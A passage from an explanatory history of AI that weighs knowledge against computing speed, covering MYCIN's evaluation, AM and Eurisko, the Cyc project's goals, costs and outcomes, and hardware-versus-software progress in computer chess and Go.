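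Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Rated acceptable | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
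| Specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges had, but the other four rejected that prescription because they wanted a second drug as well. The task was narrow too, since people had already examined the patients and written up the findings.

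Even so, a few hundred rules on a 1970s computer had reached the level of specialists. For this task, at least, hardware was not the bottleneck. Yu and colleagues credited the detailed knowledge base, which covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could and included the latest journal articles. They also noted that the program always checked for rare diseases. Five of the seven missed infections in the table came from one case of tuberculous meningitis, where a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue. Some of MYCIN's advantage therefore came from checking everything every time, a strength of computers in general.

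### AM and Eurisko

Expert systems contained only the knowledge that people had put into them. Douglas Lenat wanted programs to discover their own. His 1976 program AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for finding new ones and judging whether they were interesting. It produced hundreds of surprises, then stopped producing new ones. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

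The obvious remedy was to let the program discover heuristics the way it discovered mathematics. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* why this failed at first. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program and invented new concepts by altering the code. Small changes to mathematical code often produce sensible mathematics. For instance, a program that multiplies two numbers becomes a squaring program if it uses the same number twice. Lenat concluded that AM had succeeded because LISP and mathematics are closely related. Heuristics are not closely related to LISP, and altering their code almost always produced rules that were useless or worse.

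Lenat designed a new language for AM's successor, Eurisko. The language divided each heuristic into dozens of separate parts, so that small changes usually produced something meaningful. Eurisko worked in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships. The journalist George Johnson reported that Eurisko easily won the 1981 Traveller tournament with some help from Lenat, who had never played the game by hand.

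Eurisko stalled too, after several thousand hours of computer time. Haase (1987), who was outside the project, wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM's seeming promise had not been fulfilled and that no automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

By 1987 Lenat had changed his explanation, writing with Feigenbaum that the two programs probably had enough methods but too little knowledge to start with. They compared the programs to a campfire too far from the trees to start a forest fire. They decided that such a program needed a large share of what everybody knows about the world before it could learn much more, though they had expected computer time to be the limit.

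This explanation is possible, but Lenat did not test it by giving Eurisko a large store of everyday knowledge and running it again. The improvement he had achieved came from a better way of representing heuristics. Given the evidence from these two programs, poor methods are at least as good an explanation as missing knowledge.

### Three claims and their thresholds

Lenat and Feigenbaum built a general theory on this experience. They presented it at a conference in 1987 and published a longer version in 1991. They made three claims, each with a threshold beyond which they expected programs to improve markedly.

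Their knowledge principle holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about the subject. They described three levels of knowledge. A program first needs enough knowledge to state the problem properly. Each further piece then helps more than the last, until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. After that, extra knowledge mostly covers rare cases, and it helps even less once the program knows nearly everything the experts do. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence at many practical tasks, and that the same number again takes a program most of the way to full expertise. MYCIN's 500 rules fit this estimate.

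They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence does not require a sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. They thought researchers already understood deduction, analogy and generalisation well enough that the bottleneck was knowledge.

The breadth hypothesis explains why expert systems failed outside their subjects. A skin disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine will still hold large parts but small ones may fall through. A factory scheduling program could not adapt like this unless its builders had foreseen the hole. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge or by finding an analogy with something they know from another field.

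They expected a large improvement from a knowledge base of under a million frames, each describing one concept. Three rough estimates supported that figure. Lenat's team had started to build such a knowledge base, Cyc, and expected to need 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopaedia articles. A Japanese dictionary project planned on 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that people store about four lasting memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 in the 200,000 hours before age 21. But nobody knew whether counting articles, words or memories was a way to measure common sense.

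Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the project would take $50 million, ten years and 200 person-years of work. At that rate, each person would have to write about 5,000 frames a year, or 20 every working day. They expected that once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than from people writing frames. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would keep learning by making discoveries.

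Their third claim, which they called empirical inquiry, was that intelligence was so poorly understood that researchers should build programs that could surprise them. Lenat gave his own early program PUP5 as a bad example. It could write only the one program he had designed it to write, so its success taught him nothing. The threshold here is the difficulty of the task, because almost any method can solve a simple problem and only large, difficult ones show which ideas are wrong.

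They were most confident in the first and third claims and called the evidence for breadth strong but not overwhelming. They were much less confident in the timetable.

Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred knowledge to speed for the same reason that, in a deep chess search, choosing which moves to examine helps more than using a faster chip. They accepted that a large enough increase in speed might be enough for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech as fast as people talk. But they did not think speed would be enough for intelligence in general, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of people who wanted a simple solution.

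### Is adding facts enough?

McCarthy read a draft and wrote to both men in June 1987. He congratulated them, but said everyone had always accepted that a program needs knowledge of its subject, so the two men seemed to want to claim something stronger.

MYCIN had no information about events happening in time, so it could not plan, and it had no information that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy then asked whether its builders could add this information as further rules or would have to rewrite the program on a new foundation. If they had to rewrite it, he asked, would every expert system need rewriting every five years? He guessed that a new foundation was necessary but that most of MYCIN's rules could move to it more or less intact.

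McCarthy also asked how a program would combine separate bodies of knowledge. He imagined one that has information about horses and about children's birthday parties, but nothing that connects them. Somebody suggests bringing a horse to a party to give rides. The program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, whether the children who aren't riding should watch or do something else, and what to do about children who are frightened. Many people have never connected the two subjects either, but they can still answer these questions. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent, and he found no account of it in the draft.

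In the published paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that expert systems could not simply be joined together, because each simplifies the world in its own way. They thought that the common knowledge of a broad system would connect them, and that this knowledge only had to be consistent within each area. When an idea proved awkward to represent, the builders of Cyc would extend the notation.

Lenat and Feigenbaum postponed the question of how a program would find the relevant facts among a million. Their paper mentions in passing that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs. A computer drawing a million inferences a second would need more than 11 days for these, and they are only the first step. A broad knowledge base therefore brings back Lighthill's combinatorial explosion unless the program has a good way to choose what to consider. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed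 to wait until this became a problem, then study how people avoid the search and add that knowledge to the system.

In a 1991 review of their paper, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a more basic objection, that storing statements is not enough for understanding. A program can store the statement that water flows downhill and draw correct conclusions from it without ever having interacted with water.

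Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper had already answered objections of this kind in general terms. They admitted that their principles might not apply to perception and movement, the abilities for which Moravec wanted faster computers. They proposed to describe these abilities in enough detail for the program to reason about people using them. Such a program might work out that a person who trips could drop a glass, but it could not catch the glass.

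## What did the attempt to write down common sense by hand achieve?

Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopaedia") in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. After AM and Eurisko stalled, he hired people to write down what everybody knows. Cyc is the most direct test of the view that programs fell short because they knew too little, since its builders set out to supply the missing knowledge and predicted what would happen when they did.

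The first plan was to work through a one-volume encyclopaedia. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, counted about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They assumed that a person could encode a paragraph a day, so the work would take about 150 person-years. They planned to start with one article of each of about 400 kinds. They wrote that if this stage was still out of reach after a few years, "it will be time to rethink the entire project".

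The team soon changed its target, because an encyclopaedia leaves out what its readers already know. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives as examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

To find these facts, the builders read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. A text might say that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the text said "roof" instead of "head". The builder would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as that animals have heads.

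### Turning a sentence into logic

Cyc at first used frames, which had a slot for each property of a concept, such as its size. Even short sentences were hard to put into this form. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the wings are short in centimetres, that they are shorter than those of other water birds, or that they are small compared with the rest of the grebe. Lenat and his colleagues listed six possible meanings and made a separate slot for each.

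Frames were also awkward for sentences such as "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share a king and they do not all share a mother. By the late 1980s the builders had switched to CycL, a formal logic language that makes such differences explicit. CycL can also express beliefs, wishes and statements about other statements.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small example. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models. In slightly simplified notation, "People love their children" becomes:

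∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

Now suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether the person is smiling. The description in logic treats the walk as an event, states who did it and who saw it, and adds that the girl had never walked before. Six common-sense rules then lead to the answer:

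1. A daughter is one of her parent's children, so the girl is this person's child.
2. People love their children, so this person loves her.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so this person knows that she walked.
4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so this person is happy.
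6. Happy people smile, so this person is smiling.

In Lenat and Marcus's version, the program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Either way, a user who asks why can read the whole chain of steps in stilted but understandable English.

### Exceptions and contexts

The answer could still be wrong, because some parents do not love their children. Almost every assertion in Cyc is true only by default. The builders at first gave each one a numerical certainty, as in MYCIN, but this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They replaced the numbers with a method of comparing arguments.

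Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language and selects the one for Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

Other conflicts disappear once the program takes the situation into account. People can normally see one another's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc therefore stores every assertion in at least one context, and contexts may contradict one another. It can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context but none in the real-world context. A context for Canadian professional hockey inherits what is true of hockey and of Canadian sport in general, so nobody has to write it out again. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

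Assigning each assertion to a context let Cyc's builders keep a very large knowledge base usable without making it consistent throughout, but it also made adding knowledge slower. Jordi Conesa and colleagues, who studied a version of Cyc released to researchers, wrote in 2010 that a trained person could easily need several minutes to choose the right context for an assertion.

### More than a thousand ways to reason

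In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum postponed the question of how a program would find the relevant facts among a million, but it became urgent as Cyc grew. According to Lenat and Marcus, one step of reasoning from everything in the finished knowledge base could generate tens of billions of conclusions.

A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle derive conclusions from any set of logical statements, was far too slow, so the builders added special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. They had 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The theorem prover would follow a long chain from city to state to country and so on, but this reasoner has worked out all such chains in advance and looks up the result. Another balances chemical equations. Whenever one reasoner makes progress, the others can work on what remains.

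If an application ran too slowly, the builders showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how the experts avoided so many steps. The builders often turned the answer into a new reasoner, an algorithm for a particular kind of problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed this method in 1987, so in that respect their plan worked. But Cyc needed more than a thousand of these algorithms, which counts against their claim that researchers already understood reasoning well enough.

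After 1984, computers became thousands of times faster, but not fast enough for Cyc's general theorem prover to overcome the combinatorial explosion. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and run out of time. The team turned it off around 2010, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

### The schedule and the record

Lenat and Feigenbaum had budgeted 200 person-years and $50 million over ten years. The fullest account of what followed is *Cyc*, a history that Yuxi Liu, a doctoral student at Berkeley, compiled in 2025 from four decades of papers, talks and press reports. Most of the figures below come from it.

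| Date | Assertions | Effort or cost so far | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 million, using 50,000 concepts | not known | Learning by reading from about 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, using 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Learning by reading within ten years |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | $60 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything that humanity knows by 2011 |
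| 2015 | 15 million | not known | 95% of the necessary foundation in place |
| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Learning by reading still to come |

The number of assertions in Cyc did not grow between 1990 and 1995, partly because its builders had to re-enter their work in the new language. McCarthy had asked in 1987 whether expert systems would need rewriting every five years, and Cyc needed rewriting once.

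The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. Around 1990 Lenat's team thought they had encoded 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc could start learning for itself at somewhere between 10% and 50%. That meant they needed at least 100 million assertions, a hundred times what they had, within five years. In 1991 Lenat put the turning point at about 10 million facts. By the mid-1990s, according to an interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O*, his estimate of the rules needed for common sense had risen from one million to two million and then four million. He told the magazine that another 20 to 40 million things had to be added over the next decade.

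Lenat had some justification for calling the exact number of assertions a red herring, since a smaller knowledge base can support more conclusions than a larger one. Stating separately that a mouse is not a moose, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would take about 100 million rules. Cyc needs only one rule, that two groups of living things have no members in common unless one group includes the other.

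The speed of entry is a better test, because Lenat had predicted that each new fact would be easier to add than the last. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. That sevenfold saving is about what many industries achieve through practice. Many of the later assertions may also have been easier to write because they concerned the business of particular customers, who already had their rules on paper. When the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent.

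### Learning by reading

Lenat thought that people would have to write down about a million everyday facts before a program could read well enough to collect the rest. He had a good reason, because grammar alone does not settle the meaning of some sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators.

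By 1994 Cyc's grammar program could handle about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 the company tested a system that translated English into CycL and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers found about half of its sentences correct. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. But half is far too low for a system meant to learn on its own, because its mistakes would enter the knowledge base and help produce more. In 2023 people still checked every new assertion by hand.

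By then Cyc had three times as many assertions as Lenat had thought necessary in 1991. Either the number needed was far higher than he thought, or something other than a lack of such knowledge kept the program from reading.

### The chemistry examination

Outsiders found Cyc hard to judge. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favoured using logic in AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Liu found no results for Cyc on public tests of common sense, including the pronoun puzzles that Lenat had used as examples for decades and that language models later learned to solve.

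The best outside test was a six-month pilot on chemistry, started in 2002 by Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. It had three teams: Lenat's company Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group from SRI International, the University of Texas and Boeing. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes how each team encoded the same 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an exam that American school pupils take for university credit. The systems then answered questions that their builders had not seen and explained their answers in English. People first translated the questions into each system's formal language, so the test did not cover reading.

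All three systems did about as well as the median human candidate. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the teams had only four months to build their knowledge bases. The systems' performance is good evidence that people can write down a technical subject in a form that lets a program solve new problems, as MYCIN's builders had done for infections.

The result is weaker evidence for Cyc, because the other teams' systems also reached the human median without anything comparable to the common sense Cycorp had spent 18 years collecting. A chemistry syllabus spells out most of what a candidate needs, so everyday knowledge may have had little chance to help. The method was also expensive. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost at $10,000 a page, or $10 million for a thousand-page textbook.

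### Who paid for Cyc

Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, in 1995. Liu estimates that about half of its funding before 2010 came from American military and intelligence agencies. One product was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and covered over 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Lenat admitted in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding went to work that moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

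In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat attributed a new push for commercial customers partly to "the doneness of Cyc". The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc would turn it into a database search and explain why each patient qualified. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also names the CIA and Goldman Sachs as users. Goldman Sachs wanted to detect insider trading.

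The Cleveland project is the best evidence that general knowledge was useful. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in Cyc. But Cycorp did not publish a comparison with a system built only for that hospital. Liu concludes that every known application did the kind of work that ordinary expert systems and database companies also do. Some former employees wrote much the same in an online discussion, though their comments are anonymous.

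Lenat died in August 2023. Cycorp was still advertising its services in 2025, but it did not reply when Liu asked who ran the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether Cyc had taken any public tests. Cycorp had withdrawn the free version of Cyc in 2017 and the research version around 2019, so outsiders can no longer examine even those parts.

### Could Cyc make language models trustworthy?

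In their paper, published weeks before Lenat's death, Lenat and Marcus proposed a new use for Cyc. They argued that language models produce plausible statements without reasoning reliably about them. ChatGPT, for example, answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it, which matters in fields such as medicine.

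They suggested that Cyc could check a language model's answers, or generate billions of obvious truths for models to train on. People rarely write that cats can breathe, for instance, because everyone knows it. Language models could also translate English into CycL for Cyc. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. They thought repairing such a translation might still be easier for Cyc than starting from the English sentence.

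One weakness of the proposal is that Cyc can check a claim only after something has translated it correctly into CycL. Cyc also cannot reject a false claim about a subject it does not cover. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that chatbots handled language better, and that Cyc was often too slow for conversation.

Explicit steps do not guarantee a true conclusion either. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long from rules that are only usually true. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, all hundred would be right only 37% of the time. A person can inspect the chain and find the bad step, which is an advantage over a model that gives only an answer. But the paper describes no combined system and gives no test results, so it argues for trying the combination without showing that it works.

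### Volunteers and automatic collection

Other projects looked for cheaper ways to collect knowledge. In 1999 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began asking online volunteers to type in everyday facts in plain English. These facts grew into ConceptNet, a network of simple links such as "a knife is used for cutting". By 2017 it had about 21 million links, including many from dictionaries and other sources. Wikidata, which volunteers and their programs maintain, has more than 100 million entries, but most describe particular people, places and works, which is not what Lenat meant by common sense.

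NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, began reading web pages around the clock in 2010. After its first two months, about 74% of its facts were correct. By 2018 it had collected about 120 million possible facts, each with a level of confidence. Some of its mistakes led to others. After it classified internet cookies as baked goods, it classified computer files as baked goods too, because people delete both.

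The computer scientist Heiko Paulheim estimated in 2018 that adding one statement by hand costs between $2 and $6, with Cyc near the top of that range, while automatic methods cost between 1 and 15 cents per statement. The cheaper collections are useful for looking up facts, but most of them consist of simple links and leave out rules like those that led from a first step to a smile. Wikidata and NELL grew much larger than Cyc, but none of these collections gave programs general common sense.

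### What failed

Liu concludes that the whole project failed, because 30 million rules and $200 million produced no evidence of general intelligence. By the standard of Lenat's own predictions, this is right. But Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, credits it with now widely used methods for large-scale reasoning and for representing context. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little effect on other AI research, possibly because it was a closed system. That may explain why few people built on it, but Cyc's own builders had full access for four decades and could not get it to learn by reading.

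Slow entry by hand is part of the explanation. Lenat once estimated that a rule takes about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would produce about three million rules, so most of the 30 million assertions must have been much quicker to add. Even so, the work took ten times the planned labour. But if slow entry were the only problem, the larger collections that volunteers and programs built should have done better.

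The choice of logic seems more important. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but regarded Cyc as an experiment that showed the need for more than logic. Wolfram sells a rival system based on computation, so he is not neutral, but the history of Cyc supports him. A person with time to think could manage six readings of a sentence about a grebe's wings, but Cyc never became reliable at choosing among such readings by itself. Logic also made reasoning so slow that the builders had to invent a shortcut for one kind of problem after another.

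This counts against Lenat's belief that known methods would be enough once people had written the knowledge down, though not against his view that programs lacked common sense. In 1995 he also predicted that programs for learning and for understanding language would probably never work on a large scale without a foundation like Cyc. Language models, which learn from text without such a foundation, test that prediction.

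## Can faster machines make up for missing knowledge or better methods?

Nobody can say how much better Cyc would have done with more speed or better methods, because outsiders had no scores to compare and couldn't modify a copy of the system. Board games are easier to study because programs can play one another thousands of times, and a researcher can change a program's speed, knowledge of the game or search method while keeping the rest the same.

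Elo ratings measure the strength of both chess players and programs. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Beginners are rated around 800, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best human players.

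### How much was speed worth in chess?

Programs that examined every move overtook selective ones in the 1970s, while many designs with more chess knowledge, such as the 29-point plan the statistician Jack Good published in 1968, were never built. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, nobody claimed to have built a program from the proposals of that period, partly because it was unclear how to implement some of the ideas. In *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer observed that no competitive chess program used AI's methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow.

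McCarthy had been optimistic about computer chess. The lecture *Chess and Informatics* recounts that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy that no computer would beat Levy in a match within ten years, and won. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopaedia article, McCarthy (1978) noted that a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open the year before. He was not very impressed, because it ran on an extremely fast computer and looked at hundreds of thousands of positions for each move. He wrote, "Champion level play without excessive computation will require new ideas".

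In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the value of speed by playing versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, changing only the search depth. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra level of search was worth about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Each extra level required about six times the speed. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997), a program searching one level deeper than its opponent scores about 80% of the points, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 240.

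Relying on speed looked less promising in other games, since extra search depth helped less and less in Othello and checkers. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argued that chess was no exception and attributed its steady gains to peculiarities of the game and of the programs that played it.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, fits their view. Hsu (1999), its designer, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to see how a machine like Belle would play if it ran a thousand times faster. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2,250. Deep Blue averaged 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many, which should have let it search about four levels deeper. If each level had added 200 points, its rating would have been 3,050.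 But it beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½, which suggests a rating closer to 2,900, even though it also had more chess knowledge than Belle. The last levels must therefore have been worth much less than 200 points each.

### What Deep Blue needed besides speed

Schaeffer (2001) estimates in *A Gamut of Games* that Kasparov considered about two positions a second. Deep Blue considered a hundred million times as many and still won only narrowly. Its builders never relied on speed alone. In his slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu explained that an earlier machine, Deep Thought, could compete with grandmasters in tournaments but not in long matches, because a grandmaster who plays the same program repeatedly learns its weaknesses. Hsu's team therefore built into the chip every term for judging a position that they found in chess books, and added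 terms for the known weaknesses of computers.

Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue in 1996. For the rematch, the team roughly doubled the machine's speed and raised the number of features it could recognise in a position from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Going by the figures from Belle, doubling the speed added at most about 80 rating points. We can't tell how much the added knowledge helped, because the team changed both and six games are too few to measure the effect of either.

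McCarthy remained unimpressed by chess programs. In 2007 he quoted the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy complained that programmers had behaved like geneticists who organise fruit fly races and breed flies to win them. He still believed that a better understanding of human play would allow programs to do far less calculation.

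### New programs on old computers

We can test part of this belief by running a recent program at the speed of an old machine. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016 that did not use neural networks. He limited the number of positions it could examine, played 10,000 games, and converted the results to the speeds of older computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, so it would not have needed a supercomputer.

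His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), gives the rating at each level of effort:

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in the three minutes available for a typical move. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating with around 100,000, several hundred thousand times fewer. The comparison is rough, because Stockfish's ratings come from games between programs and Kasparov's from games between people. But even a large error would leave most of the gap, so McCarthy was right that new ideas could replace a great deal of calculation. Stockfish still examined far more positions than a person, who would get through only 360 in three minutes at two a second.

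In the second post, Hippke used direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors and moved the date when a desktop computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Desktop programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to around ten years of hardware progress. His measurements may support an earlier date. A 1995 Pentium examined about 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes, which corresponds to a rating of about 3,200 in the table. But one estimate in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* was lower, at 2,900 to 2,950 for the slightly newer Stockfish 11 on the same processor.

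These experiments leave out how programmers found the better methods. Hippke explained in reply to a question that Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games. A desktop computer of 1994 could have run the finished program, but it could not have played that many test games in a reasonable time, so its owner could not easily have developed the program. Moravec made much the same argument in 1976.

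In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments on how old chess programs would do on new machines. Hippke reported his attempts in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a family of programs that were among the strongest of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish on the same modern computer, so the faster machine did not make up for its older methods.

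Hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish, because the gap between two programs can't be measured if one never wins. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good home processors became only about eight times faster in those years. That eightfold gain closed 189 points of the difference between the versions. The full difference was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke credited 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software. He tested only fast games, where each side had 30 seconds or less.

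### Hardware and software in other fields

Grace had reached a similar conclusion in 2013 after reviewing six fields, including game playing, where she treated chess and Go separately.

| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5 to 15% a year in competitions | None, because the competitions held hardware fixed |
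| Chess | 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear, but computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Large gains in selected programs | About half |
| Scheduling and similar optimisation problems | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None, because the tests used the same modern hardware |
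| Machine learning | Steady gains in accuracy that became much smaller | No estimate |

Overall, she estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She warned that people tend to report the fields where software has improved fastest. In one collection of examples, a logical formula that took half an hour to solve in 1994 took a hundredth of a second in 2001. But a researcher had chosen those examples to illustrate progress, and nobody recorded which computers had run them.

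*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes more of the improvement to hardware, from 49 to 94% across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. These statistical estimates are less reliable than Hippke's experiments, because computers and software improved over the same years. But his table also shows diminishing returns, since Stockfish loses only 14 points when its effort is halved near the top.

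Giving each ingredient a percentage can also wrongly suggest that their contributions simply add up. Hippke found that new software had less of an advantage on the slowest machines, where no program can examine enough positions to play well.

### Go

Even as machines got faster, programs took longer to become strong at Go than at chess. Players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. There are usually hundreds of legal moves, and nothing as simple as counting pieces gives a good estimate of who is ahead. In 2007 McCarthy thought the missing mechanism was dividing a position into smaller areas, analysing each one and then working out how they affect each other. People do this, while programs considered the board as a whole. He called the programs' poor play a "scandalous weakness" and expected research to overcome it sooner or later.

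Programs were already improving. From 2006 the best ones used Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many quick, partly random games to the end and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Doubling the number of these practice games added about 100 rating points, though less at higher levels. Grace cites a 2008 experiment in which the stronger program MoGo needed 64 practice games per move to match the weaker FatMan, which played 1,024. At that level, MoGo's better methods had the same effect as playing sixteen times as many games.

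AlphaGo, which DeepMind announced in 2016, added two neural networks to this kind of search. The first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players to predict good moves, so the program could ignore most legal moves. The second learned from games the program had played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

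DeepMind then stopped using human games for training. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and learned by playing itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's AI chips instead of the older version's 48. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It used 5,000 chips to generate practice games and overtook the chess program Stockfish 8 after four hours of training.

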